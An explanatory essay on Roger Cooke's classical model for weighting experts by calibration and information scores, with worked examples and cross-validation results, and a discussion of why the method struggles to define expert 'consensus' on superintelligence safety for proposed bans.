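# Weighting experts by past accuracy when the question is the safety of superintelligence

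## Why experts are tested, and why superintelligence is a hard case

Expert elicitation is the practice of asking people who know a field for numerical estimates, and how uncertain they are about them, when nobody has the data to settle a question. Analysts have used it to estimate the consequences of nuclear accidents, the behaviour of volcanoes and the health effects of fine particles in the air. The experts usually disagree, sometimes widely, and someone then has to combine their answers into one. Roger Cooke developed a method for this called the classical model. Each expert also answers test questions to which the analyst has the answers, and those who do well on the test count for more in the combined result.

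Superintelligence, meaning an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, seems both a natural subject for weighting experts by past accuracy and a very awkward one. No such system exists, so there are no data, and experts disagree about whether anyone could build one safely. Their opinions also matter to a concrete proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that ..." and the public is firmly in favour. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, counted 71,390 signatures by late July 2026.

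The signatories include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, according to Castanet's report from the launch, *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also signed, wrote that the statement only proposes to require adequate safety measures and is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". On his reading, the two conditions matter most because they determine when the prohibition ends.

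A poll can check the condition about the public. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, reports a US poll in which 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. There is no comparable way to check the condition about scientists, because the Statement does not include a list of the people whose agreement would count, a figure for "broad" or a procedure for asking them.

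American legislators have since taken up the ban, first with the consensus condition and then without it. A draft bill that the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) prepared in March quotes the consensus clause alongside the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause. By September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill that is still in committee, listed no test of consensus for lifting the ban. It instead proposes a new federal agency with a board of AI experts to give it "independent scientific and technical advice". The agency would still need some way to decide whom to believe when board members disagree.

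The obvious way to establish a consensus is to ask many scientists and count their answers, which treats every answer as equally good. Suppose a regulator asks four experts for the probability that humans would lose control of the first superintelligent system, and gets 1%, 2%, 30% and 60% (the numbers are invented). The simple average is about 23%, but the result would be 1.5% if the first two experts got all the weight and 45% if the last two did. The regulator's policy depends on how the same four answers are weighted, so the weights need a justification that the losing side can inspect.

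### What an elicited answer looks like

Suppose a taxi dispatcher wants to know how long a drive to the airport will take next Friday afternoon. A driver who answers "45 minutes" hasn't told her how sure he is, so she asks him for three times: one he thinks the drive has only a 5% chance of taking less than, one it is equally likely to fall above or below, and one it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. He says 35, 45 and 80 minutes. These are his 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, and they mean he is 90% sure the drive will take between 35 and 80 minutes. The range extends further above 45 minutes than below it because a traffic jam can add half an hour, while an empty road can't save that much.

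One journey is not enough to tell whether the driver's numbers are any good. If the drive takes 85 minutes, he may just have been unlucky, since he allowed a one-in-twenty chance that it would run past his 95% quantile. Suppose the dispatcher has logs of twenty past journeys on various routes, which the driver has never seen, and asks him for three numbers on each. If his ranges are right, about one true time should fall below his 5% quantile, about one above his 95% quantile, and about eighteen in between. If six of the twenty run past his 95% quantile, something is wrong, because a driver whose ranges were right would have that much bad luck only about once in 3,000 such tests, provided the journeys do not share a cause of delay, such as one snowstorm.

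The drive next Friday is the dispatcher's *target question*, the one she wants answered and whose answer nobody knows when she asks. The twenty logged journeys are *seed questions*. The dispatcher knows their answers or will soon learn them, but the driver does not know them when he answers. Cooke and Goossens, in *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*, also require that seed questions come from the experts' own field, so a quiz on river lengths would not be suitable for taxi drivers.

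*Calibration* is the match between the probabilities people state and how often things turn out that way. Cooke's *calibration score*, which he also calls statistical accuracy, is the p-value of a test of whether the true answers fall inside an expert's stated ranges as often as the expert said they would. A score near zero means that luck is a poor explanation for the misses. Calibration alone is not enough, because a driver who always answered "between five minutes and five hours" would seldom be wrong but would give no useful information. The classical model therefore also has an *information score*, which rises as the ranges get narrower compared with a flat spread over all plausible values.

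### Why the stated uncertainty needs checking

Most professional experts fail this test. In 33 elicitations that clients commissioned after 2006, 320 experts answered seed questions from their own fields. Of these, 227 had a calibration score below 0.05, the traditional level at which statisticians reject a hypothesis. Half of all the experts scored below 0.005, and roughly a third below 0.0001. The score penalises any mismatch between stated ranges and true answers, so some of these experts may have given ranges that were too wide or consistently too high. Still, for most of them, the test results were a good reason not to take their stated ranges at face value.

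The other 93 experts did pass at the 5% level, and 25 of the 33 panels had at least one member whose calibration was acceptable. These passes matter more for weighting than the failures do, because there would be nothing to gain from telling experts apart if all were equally bad. Reputation is a doubtful guide to which experts are good. In the few studies where experts rated one another, those ranked higher by the group tended to perform worse, so the limited evidence doesn't support a regulator simply picking the most eminent names.

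There are two standard ways to combine a panel's estimates. *Equal weights* is the simple average of the experts' probability distributions and is the usual comparison. *Performance weights* are proportional to each expert's calibration score times their information score, and an expert whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets zero weight. Even a distinguished expert can get zero, but it applies only to their uncertainty estimates in that one study, and their reasoning stays on the record.

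Forecasters of politics and economics arrived at a similar idea separately. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project scored people on their predictions of current events and used the scores to narrow a large pool to a small, very accurate group. A *superforecaster* is a generalist chosen for a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Cooke, in *Building on Foundations* (2021), an interview about his method, counts such elimination as a form of performance weighting, but he thinks it takes too much time and too many people to work for questions in science and engineering, where a panel has about ten members.

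### Where the test came from

The spread among experts became hard to ignore in 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study, also known as the Rasmussen report. The study assessed accident risks in commercial nuclear power plants, and its authors printed the experts' raw estimates. In the interview, Cooke says this exposed "very large differences between experts" and so raised the problems of how to combine estimates and how to validate them. He also says the authors then selected the distributions they used in "a rather inscrutable fashion". Analysts in the next generation of studies were more transparent. They recorded the experts' reasons and averaged their distributions with equal weights, but they still accepted every expert's estimates without testing that expert's accuracy.

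Cooke treated each expert as a statistical hypothesis that the seed questions could reject. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) date the classical model to his publications of 1987, 1988 and 1991, the last of which is the book *Experts in Uncertainty*. The method's first large trial was in nuclear safety. From 1990 to 1999, the European Commission and the US nuclear regulator jointly studied the computer codes that predict the consequences of reactor accidents, using structured expert judgment to quantify the uncertainty (Cooke and Goossens 1999, *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*). A later database paper by Cooke and Goossens reviewed 45 panels, all done under contract for clients who reviewed and approved the results, and nearly all with seed questions.

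Cooke calls the aim of all this "rational consensus", meaning that the experts commit in advance to the result of combining their judgments, whether or not it matches what each of them privately believes. The Statement's "broad scientific consensus" presumably has the more ordinary meaning that most scientists have come to hold the same view.

### The missing answers

The classical model needs questions from the relevant field whose answers are known. For rare events, these are often easier to find than it might seem, because the components of a rare event may be common. Few people have seen a severe reactor accident, but experimenters can release a harmless gas and measure how it drifts, and an analyst can turn those measurements into seed questions for a panel on fallout.

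Nobody can write a test question with a known answer about a superintelligent system, because no such system exists to measure. In some of Cooke's studies, people later observed the target quantities, which allowed a direct check on the panel. For superintelligence, that check would be possible only after someone had built the system, too late to help decide whether to rely on the experts' judgment in building it.

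The target question is also not yet precise enough to answer. "Safely and controllably" is not a quantity, and an analyst would have to replace it with something observable, such as the number of years before operators first try to shut the system down and fail. Cooke holds that anyone who wants to quantify a notion must first give it an operational meaning. Superintelligence itself has several competing definitions. In the Statement's preamble it is AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while Hardin's announcement has "most cognitive tasks". Sanders and Casar set a lower bar, capabilities that "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks, and add as an alternative the ability to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), a British bill that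 Alex Sobel MP introduced in September 2026 covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or circumvent human authorities. That definition largely settles whether such a system would be controllable. Two experts who agree about every fact could give opposite answers to "is it safe?" because they are thinking of different systems.

Forecasters of artificial general intelligence, which is AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level, face a milder version of the same difficulty. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that its arrival is a one-time event that has not happened, so nobody has a track record on it. They add that a forecaster may be well calibrated on short, well-specified questions, such as whether a model will pass a given benchmark score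 by a given year, and poorly calibrated on long, fuzzy ones. AI researchers know the field without being trained forecasters, superforecasters have the opposite profile, and the report finds "no empirical basis for weighting them". (Language models drafted most of this RAND report and its human authors directed and checked the work. The point about track records needs no authority behind it; the one about weighting is a claim about the evidence, and evidence can change.)

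In virtually every application, clients ask Cooke whether the seed questions represent the target. His standard reply is to ask whether they would give equal weight on the target to an expert who was accurate and informative on the seed questions and one who was massively overconfident on them. Most people would not, and by admitting that they accept a good part of the method. This reply works because the seed and target questions usually belong to the same field, so a bad score on one is at least a warning about the other. With superintelligence, a reasonable person might give the two experts equal weight, because an expert who knows precisely how this year's models perform may be no better than an overconfident colleague at judging a system that can outthink its overseers.

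The method depends on *transfer*, the degree to which accuracy on seed questions predicts accuracy on the target question. Whether there is any transfer to superintelligence safety depends on two questions that can be investigated. The first is whether any seed question, about present AI or anything else with a known answer, bears on how a superintelligent system would behave. The second is whether accuracy on near-term AI forecasts, which anyone can check within months or a few years, predicts accuracy on safety.

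## How the classical model scores and weights experts

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a classical-model study of fairly typical size. Researchers led from the University of Notre Dame wanted to know how much ship-borne invasive species had cost the US Great Lakes region. Nobody can observe what the lakes would be like if the St. Lawrence Seaway had never let in ocean-going ships, so the researchers asked nine experts 41 target questions, along with 13 seed questions.

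### Seed questions and ranges

The seed questions in that study asked for figures for 2006, such as the weight of fish landed commercially and the number of days people spent sport fishing. Government agencies had not yet released these figures when the experts answered, so the researchers waited for the annual reports. The target questions asked for the same quantities in 2025, and for what they would have been in both years without the invaders.

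Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, rank seed questions by whether they come from the same subject as the target questions and whether their answers will only become available later. Questions with both properties are best, and old data from a neighbouring subject is a last resort. Most studies use seed questions with only one of these properties. For example, analysts had no data on how a parasite would affect a species of oyster it had only recently reached, so they asked about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster.

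Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane argue for at least 15 if there are no more than 35 target questions and the experts have a full day, though they say this is based on experience rather than proper studies of how experts tire. The 33 studies after 2006 used between seven and 17, most often ten.

The analyst then interviews the experts, usually separately and after some training in giving probabilities. For every question, seed or target, each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, as the taxi driver did for his airport run. If the seed answers already exist, the analyst has to supervise this part, presumably so that nobody looks them up.

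### From misses to a calibration score

The three quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins: below the 5% quantile, from there to the median, from the median to the 95% quantile, and above it. If the expert's ranges are right, the expected shares of true answers in these bins are p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Write the shares that actually turn up as s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). The analyst measures the mismatch with this statistic:

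2N·I(s;p) = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

Here N is the number of seed questions and ln is the natural logarithm. The sum in the brackets, I(s;p), is the *relative information* of s with respect to p, which is zero when they match exactly and grows as they diverge. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. The factor 2N gives the same mismatch more weight when there are more seed questions.

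If the expert's ranges are right, and if the seed questions are independent of one another (which they may not be when they share a common cause), then for large N this number behaves like a draw from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. There are three because any three of the shares determine the fourth. The calibration score is the probability that such a draw would be at least as large as the expert's own result:

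Cal = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N·I(s;p))

In an invented example, two experts answer the same ten seed questions. All ten true answers fall inside expert A's 90% ranges, five below her medians and five above. Five of the ten fall outside expert B's 90% ranges.

| Bin | Expected share p | A's answers | A's s·ln(s/p) | B's answers | B's s·ln(s/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% quantile | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.5375 |
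| 5% quantile to median | 0.45 | 5 | 0.0527 | 3 | −0.1216 |
| Median to 95% quantile | 0.45 | 5 | 0.0527 | 2 | −0.1622 |
| Above 95% quantile | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.2773 |
| Sum, I(s;p) | | | 0.1054 | | 0.5310 |

Multiplying by 2N = 20 gives 2.11 for A and 10.62 for B. A chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2.11 with probability 0.55 and 10.62 with probability 0.014, so those are the two calibration scores. (A spreadsheet will do this last step; in Excel the function is CHISQ.DIST.RT.)

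A's result is not perfect. An expert whose 90% ranges were exactly right would capture all ten answers only about 35% of the time, since 0.9 to the tenth power is 0.35. A may be slightly too cautious, but ten questions are too few to show it. Nobody can score 1 on ten questions, because that would require half an answer in each outer bin. The best possible score is 0.83, for counts of one, four, four and one.

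Small differences between good scores mean very little. Hanea and Nane give an example in which two experts state identical 90% ranges on ten questions, but four of one expert's medians hit the true answer exactly. Exact hits count as falling in the lower middle bin, which unbalances her counts, so she scores 0.39 while the other expert scores 0.83. In their simulations, the chi-square curve fitted the statistic well with 100 seed questions but poorly with ten. They advise treating any score above roughly 0.05 as good calibration. But the weights use the raw score, so if the two experts had equal information scores, the one who scored 0.83 would get about twice the weight for no good reason.

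### The information score

To measure how narrow an expert's ranges are, the analyst takes, for each question, the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, if it is available, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of this interval that the expert's four bins take up, then the score for that question is:

Inf = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

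The expert's overall information score is the average over the seed questions. It is zero for someone who spreads probability evenly over the whole interval. (For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, analysts do the same on a logarithmic scale.)

For a question about a percentage, the interval runs from 0 to 100. If an expert gives quantiles of 40, 50 and 60, the bins take up 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 of the interval, and the information score is 1.15. Wider quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score only 0.55. An expert who gives 15, 17 and 75 also scores 1.15, although her 90% range is three times as wide as the first expert's, because she puts 45% of her probability between 15 and 17. So a high information score usually goes with narrow ranges, but not always.

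The information score hardly depends on the true answers, and any expert can raise it by moving their quantiles closer together, so it can't serve as a weight by itself. It also depends on how widely the other experts' answers spread, so scores from different studies are not strictly comparable.

### The weights

The weight of expert e, before rescaling so that all the weights add up to 1, is:

w(e) = Cal(e) × Inf(e) if Cal(e) ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

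where α is the cut-off. Suppose that A has an information score of 1.0 and B, whose ranges are a good deal narrower, has 1.8. With a cut-off low enough to keep both of them, A's weight is 0.550 × 1.0 = 0.550 and B's is 0.0140 × 1.8 = 0.025. The total is 0.575, so A gets about 96% of the weight and B about 4%.

B's extra information made almost no difference. He would need an information score of about 39 to match A's combined score, and Hanea and Nane found scores between 0.25 and 3.81 among 322 experts in the older Delft studies. The information score is logarithmic, so halving the distances between the quantiles adds only about 0.6 to it, while the calibration score falls roughly exponentially as misses accumulate. Colson and Cooke report that within a study, information typically varies by a factor of about three and calibration by several orders of magnitude. In the Great Lakes study,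 calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion.

One requirement for the weights in Cooke (2016), *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert*, is that calibration should dominate, so that information separates only experts who are about equally well calibrated. Otherwise an overconfident expert could gain influence by being more overconfident.

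A's advantage grows with more questions. If A and B had produced the same shares on twenty seed questions instead of ten, A would score 0.24 and B 0.00009, and A would get 99.9% of the weight. Both scores fall because twenty questions give stronger evidence than ten that A is too cautious and B too confident.

The weights also reflect only how experts score relative to one another, which is a problem when the whole panel does badly. Two experts with calibration scores of 0.0001 and 0.000001 have both failed by any reasonable standard, yet with equal information scores the first would get 99% of the weight. Hanea and Nane think equal weights are much better in such cases.

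### Pooling, and how the cut-off is chosen

To combine the forecasts, the analyst turns each expert's three quantiles into a probability distribution by spreading the probability evenly within each bin. The combined forecast is the weighted average of these distributions. If Fₑ(x) is the probability that expert e assigns to the answer being x or less, the combined probability is the sum of w(e) × Fₑ(x) over the experts, divided by the sum of the weights.

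Averaging the quantiles is easier than averaging the distributions, and many people do it by default, but it gives a different result. Suppose expert A gives 5, 15 and 25 for a target percentage, and expert B gives 40, 50 and 60. Averaging their quantiles equally gives a 90% range from 22.5 to 42.5, most of which lies between 25 and 40, where neither expert expects the answer to be. Cooke found that in 18 of the 33 post-2006 studies, the averaged quantiles would fail the calibration test at the 5% level.

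Averaging the distributions keeps both opinions in the result, and even a small weight can matter a lot. With 96% on A and 4% on B, the combined median is about 15.5, close to A's own, but the combined 95% quantile is about 51, compared with 25 for A alone. B's 4% doubles the upper end of the range because it is nearly as large as the 5% of probability that lies beyond that end. If the question were about the chance of a disaster, a regulator would care a great deal whether B's weight was 4% or zero.

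The cut-off is the calibration score an expert needs to be kept in the pool. To choose it, the analyst tries each expert's score in turn, from the lowest, which keeps everyone, to the highest, which keeps only the best-calibrated expert. For each cut-off, the analyst pools the remaining experts' answers to the seed questions, reads off the quantiles of the pooled forecast, and counts how many true answers fall in each of its four bins. The analyst then scores the pooled forecast like another expert, multiplying its calibration by its information, and uses the cut-off with the highest product. For A and B, the choice is between the 96–4 mixture and A alone, and it depends on where their quantiles lie on each of the ten questions.

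Cooke's *Response to discussants* (2008) credits this procedure to the decision analyst Simon French. The theory required a cut-off above zero but didn't specify its value. Willy Aspinall, who has run many of these panels, prefers to set it low enough that every expert keeps some weight. Cooke says this is not really consistent with the theory but has worked well in practice.

Choosing the cut-off this way often leaves very few experts with any weight. In the Great Lakes study, only two of the nine had any. Their pooled forecast scored 0.928 on calibration, against 0.044 for equal weights. The cut-off is chosen to maximise the score on these same seed questions, so a high score is unsurprising, and only other questions can show whether the weights improve the answer. Both methods gave similar medians for the cost of the invasive species, but the equal-weight ranges were on average 34% wider.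 In 15 of the 33 studies, a single expert got all the weight. According to Colson and Cooke, this usually happened because adding a second expert diluted the best one's performance, not because everyone else had failed.

Some analysts recompute the information part of the weight for every question, so an expert who gives a wider range on a question gets less weight on it. This helps only if experts can tell which questions they know less about.

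### Does honesty pay?

An expert who knows these formulas might answer strategically. Statisticians discourage this with *proper scoring rules*. A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) defines a rule as strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probabilities she believes. Bruno de Finetti introduced such rules in 1937 for this purpose.

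Some sensible-looking scoring rules are not proper, meaning that a forecaster can expect a better score by misstating her beliefs. Suppose her score is the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she believes there is a 60% chance of rain and says so, she expects to score 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If she claims to be certain of rain, she expects 0.60, so she does better by exaggerating. The quadratic rule fixes this by taking twice the probability she gave to the actual outcome and subtracting the squares of all her stated probabilities. Under this rule, she expects 0.52 if she reports her true belief and 0.20 if she claims certainty.

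The classical model's weights are proper in a weaker sense. Cooke's proof is about an expert's average probabilities over many questions, and it holds only as the number of questions grows without limit. In that limit, an expert who states her real quantiles expects a calibration score near one half, because the p-values of a true hypothesis are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If she states quantiles she does not believe, her expected calibration score shrinks to zero, and a higher information score cannot make up for this as long as information scores are bounded.

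Ten questions are far from that limit, and a guarantee about averages doesn't stop an expert from misstating some answers to offset others. Suppose an expert knows all ten seed answers almost exactly. Honest answers would earn her a score of about 0.5 on average. But she could put her range far too high on one question and far too low on another, then shift her ranges on the other eight so that four true answers fall just below her median and four just above. Her counts would be one, four, four and one, and she would get the maximum score of 0.83 every time, although none of her ten answers would be what she believed.

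Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weighting scheme gives experts a positive incentive to report their beliefs honestly "for each variable". Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, lists this objection among the standing criticisms of the method.

In his reply, Cooke did not claim that the incentive exists for each variable. He wrote that he had nothing to add to the theory in his 1991 book, and that rewarding individual answers is a different goal from getting accurate and informative combinations. To illustrate, he compared two imaginary weather forecasters who each give a probability of rain for 1,000 days. Both say 5% on 100 of the days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains on 5 of the 5% days, 15 of the 15% days and so on, so he is perfectly calibrated.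 For the second, it never rains when she says less than 50% and always rains when she says more. Her calibration is very poor, yet the quadratic rule scores her higher, at 0.835 to his 0.665.

This happens because the quadratic rule adds how well a forecaster sorts the rainy days from the dry ones to how well the stated percentages match the frequencies. The second forecaster earns 1 for sorting perfectly and loses only 0.165 for her bad percentages. Cooke's example shows that a proper rule for single events is a poor measure of calibration, but it's less clear that the better-calibrated first forecaster is more useful. A farmer who noticed the pattern would much rather have the second, since he could read every "65%" as a certainty. A client who feeds the stated probabilities straight into a risk model, as the nuclear agencies did, would be better off with the first.

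Clemen's objection holds in theory, but its practical importance is probably modest, because the trick with the ten questions only works for someone who already knows the answers well, and the gain is less than a factor of two. Proper scoring rules for single quantities also exist. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance*, tested one, a version of the continuous ranked probability score, on 6,761 expert forecasts. Combinations based on it were competitive with the classical model on calibration, but the score was more lenient towards badly calibrated experts because it does not detect a consistent tendency to guess too high or too low.

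A bigger problem for a panel on superintelligence is that the incentive applies only to questions whose answers become known. An expert with strong feelings about a ban could answer every seed question honestly, earn weight, and then skew the one answer the regulator cares about. In ordinary studies, analysts can get some protection by mixing seed questions with target questions, and Hanea and Nane point out that experts may not recognise a seed question whose answer lies in the future. Mixing would not help here, because experts would recognise a question about superintelligence as a target.

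### Quantities and yes-or-no events

Cooke designed this method for quantities measurable on a continuous scale, such as tonnes of fish or metres of sea-level rise. Many questions about the safety of superintelligence are yes-or-no questions, such as whether its operators will lose control of it. An expert answers these with a single probability, so there are no quantiles or bins.

Scoring experts on the probabilities they give to events takes many more questions than scoring them on quantiles. With quantiles, every seed question tests the same four percentages, so ten questions can be combined into one test. With events, each question may have a different stated probability, and the analyst needs enough events at each probability to compare it with how often they happen. Suppose that an expert gives a 10% chance to each of ten unrelated events and two of them happen. If 10% was right, two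 or more would happen about 26% of the time. If the real figure was 30%, two or fewer would happen about 38% of the time. Even ten questions at a single stated probability are therefore too few to distinguish 10% from 30%, and rare events require still more.

Cooke's 1991 book includes a version of the model for events, with a different calibration test and entropy (a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is) in place of the information score. Hanea and Nane report that analysts have seldom applied it and that Excalibur, the standard software, does not include it. They also advise against mixing questions about events with questions about quantities in one study. Seed questions should have exactly the same format as the targets, because there is no reason to expect skill at one kind of task to carry over to another. In the couple of studies that compared the two skills, experts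 who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating the dependence between quantities. A panel that gives a probability of losing control would therefore need many yes-or-no seed questions.

The alternative is to turn the event into a quantity, such as the time until the first failed shutdown, but this works only for experts who think the failure will eventually happen. An expert who believes there is a 60% chance that it never happens cannot give a median time, because her probability of failure by any date is at most 40%.

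Small counts cause a similar difficulty. Hanea and Nane describe asking how many of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased. If an expert's median is one, the only lower count she can give for her 5% quantile is zero, and a continuous model then assigns a 5% chance to a negative number of diseased reefs. The number of serious failures among the first few superintelligent systems would also be a small count. A failure rate over thousands of test runs would fit the method much better, but measuring it requires a system to test.

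## Whether performance weights improve the answer

The Great Lakes researchers compared performance weights with equal weights on the same seed questions they had used to set the performance weights, but they needed a good forecast on the target questions.

### The record on the questions that set the weights

The 45 studies in the TU Delft database, which run up to 2006, are hard to compare because their panels ranged from four to 77 experts and from five to 55 seed questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore analysed 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, which were better documented and had four to 21 experts each. These studies cover subjects such as volcanic hazards, airport safety, cast-iron gas pipes and the transmission of a deer disease to humans. Colson and Cooke left out two large programmes, one on the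 Montserrat volcano and one on food-borne disease for the World Health Organization, because the same experts sat on many of the panels.

On the questions used to set the weights, performance weights had a higher combined score (calibration times information) than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, typically by a factor of 3.4. Using only each panel's best expert also beat equal weights, by a factor of 1.8. The lead was smaller on calibration alone, where Colson and Cooke's 2018 review found performance weights ahead in 26 of the 33 studies, using weights that vary from question to question.

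The same review gives a slightly worse count than the one cited earlier, with 233 of 320 individual experts below 0.05 instead of 227. Later panels did no better. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the data to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Its supplement, *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, reports that only 140 of the experts passed at the 5% level.

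In-sample comparisons, which test the weights on the same questions used to set them, overstate the method's benefit because luck on those questions counts as skill. Suppose all ten experts on a panel are perfectly calibrated. On ten seed questions, chance alone would typically spread their calibration scores from about 0.1 to about 0.7. If their information scores were equal, the luckiest expert would get about seven times the weight of the unluckiest, and the combined forecast would look better on those questions than it would on new ones. Choosing the cut-off to maximise the combined forecast's score adds to the effect.

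### Scoring on questions the weights have not seen

The usual remedy is *cross-validation*. With ten seed questions, an analyst can compute the weights from eight, use them to combine the experts' answers to the other two, and score the combined forecast. The analyst does this for each of the 45 possible pairs and averages the scores. Equally weighted forecasts are scored on the same pairs, although equal weights don't depend on the other eight questions.

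The analyst has to compromise on how many questions to hold out. Two questions make a very crude test, because a forecast can get only five calibration scores on them: about 0.94 if one answer falls in each of the two middle bins, 0.36 if both fall in the same middle bin, 0.19 if one falls outside the 90% range, and 0.03 or 0.007 if both do. Holding out more questions makes the test better but the weights worse, because fewer questions are left to tell the experts apart. Colson and Cooke found that the experts' weights swung widely until about 70% of the questions were used to set them, and chose to use 80%.

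| Questions used for scoring | Studies where performance weights scored higher | Typical ratio to the equal-weight score |
|---|---|---|
| The same ones that set the weights (Colson and Cooke) | 32 of 33 | 3.36 |
| Held-out 20% (Colson and Cooke) | 26 of 33 | 1.44 |
| Held-out sets of every size (Colson and Cooke) | 23 of 33 | 1.32 |
| Held-out 20%, with 16 further studies (Cooke and colleagues) | 42 of 49 | 1.63 |

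Performance weights still beat equal weights on held-out questions, but by much less than on the questions that set the weights. They won in 26 of 33 studies, and if the two methods were equally good, 26 or more wins would happen about once in a thousand times. In the Great Lakes study, performance weights had a combined score more than ten times that of equal weights on the questions that set the weights, but only 1.02 times on held-out questions. In a study of surgical procedures, they clearly won on the questions that set the weights but scored less than half as high as equal weights on held-out questions. In a study of errors by flight crews, their held-out score was more than seven times that of equal weights.

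The one-in-a-thousand figure assumes the 33 studies are independent, which slightly overstates the evidence. Six of them evaluated the same foundation's programme for enrolling children in health insurance, each in a different state, and performance weights won all six. Counting those six as a single win leaves 21 wins out of 28, which is still good evidence because it would happen by chance about six times in a thousand.

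Performance weights gave more informative forecasts than equal weights, but somewhat worse calibrated ones. In the 49 studies, performance weights had an average calibration score of 0.43 on held-out questions, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would score about 0.5 on average on a long test and 0.56 on a test of two questions, so equal weights did about as well as possible. In the 33 studies, performance weights were about twice as informative as equal weights, and Cooke and colleagues estimate that doubling the information score roughly halves the width of the 90% ranges.

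This is slightly awkward for a method whose designer wanted calibration to dominate. Colson and Cooke reply that a gap of 0.1 is small for a score that typically varies by a factor of 10,000 within a panel of five experts. That is fair, since neither average suggests that the ranges are badly wrong. Someone planning a budget would probably accept slightly worse calibration for ranges half as wide. A regulator who mainly cares about the worst 5% of outcomes might not, and tests on two held-out questions provide very little evidence about those outcomes.

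The gain from performance weights depends mostly on how well calibrated the panel's best expert is, and it is usually small when all the experts are poorly calibrated. In the 49 studies, the typical ratio was 2.1 when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5 and 1.2 when it was below. The numbers of experts and seed questions made little difference.

Cooke and colleagues also tested single best guesses, which the weights do not directly reward. They compared three ways of getting one number from a panel: averaging the experts' medians, taking the median of the equal-weighted distribution, and taking the median of the performance-weighted distribution. The typical error from averaging medians was 46% larger than from equal-weighted distributions and 65% larger than from performance-weighted ones. Equal weighting therefore produced errors only about 13% larger than performance weighting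 did, and this comparison is in-sample. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining their distributions instead of averaging their medians, which requires no seed questions.

One of their examples shows how much this can matter. In a panel for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200.

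### The dispute over held-out questions

Clemen was the first to test performance weights on questions that had not been used to set them. He removed one seed question at a time, recomputed the weights from the rest and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine of the 14 studies he examined, but if the two methods were equally good, a result of nine or more would still occur about 21% of the time. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng applied the same procedure to more of the Delft studies. They found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

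Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In his example, one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, the two have done equally well and get equal weight, so the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert has done better on the remaining nine tosses and gets four times the weight of the second, which moves the forecast to 68% for heads. This forecast gives only a 32% chance to the removed toss, which was tails. The same happens in reverse when a head is removed. Over all ten tosses, the weighted forecasts give the actual results a probability about 100 times lower than a constant 50% forecast does.

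The example is convincing because removing a toss always moves the weights away from its result. A fresh toss would be equally likely to land either way, and the forecast would lose about 7% per toss on average instead of 36%. But the 7% is a real loss from learning weights from few data. Holding out two tosses instead of one weakens the bias without removing it, so the bias probably also counts against performance weights in Colson and Cooke's own test.

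Cooke also disputes Lin and Cheng's numbers. In his 2016 supplement, he compared the in-sample scores in their 2008 paper with the published ones and found large differences. For a study on space debris, they gave performance weights a combined score of 0.000006, but the published figure was 0.25. He could not identify the studies behind six of their 28 entries. He concedes that some of the published values came from old software that used a crude approximation, which may explain part of one discrepancy. Until somebody reruns the analysis of the 40 studies with checked code, its null result is weak evidence.

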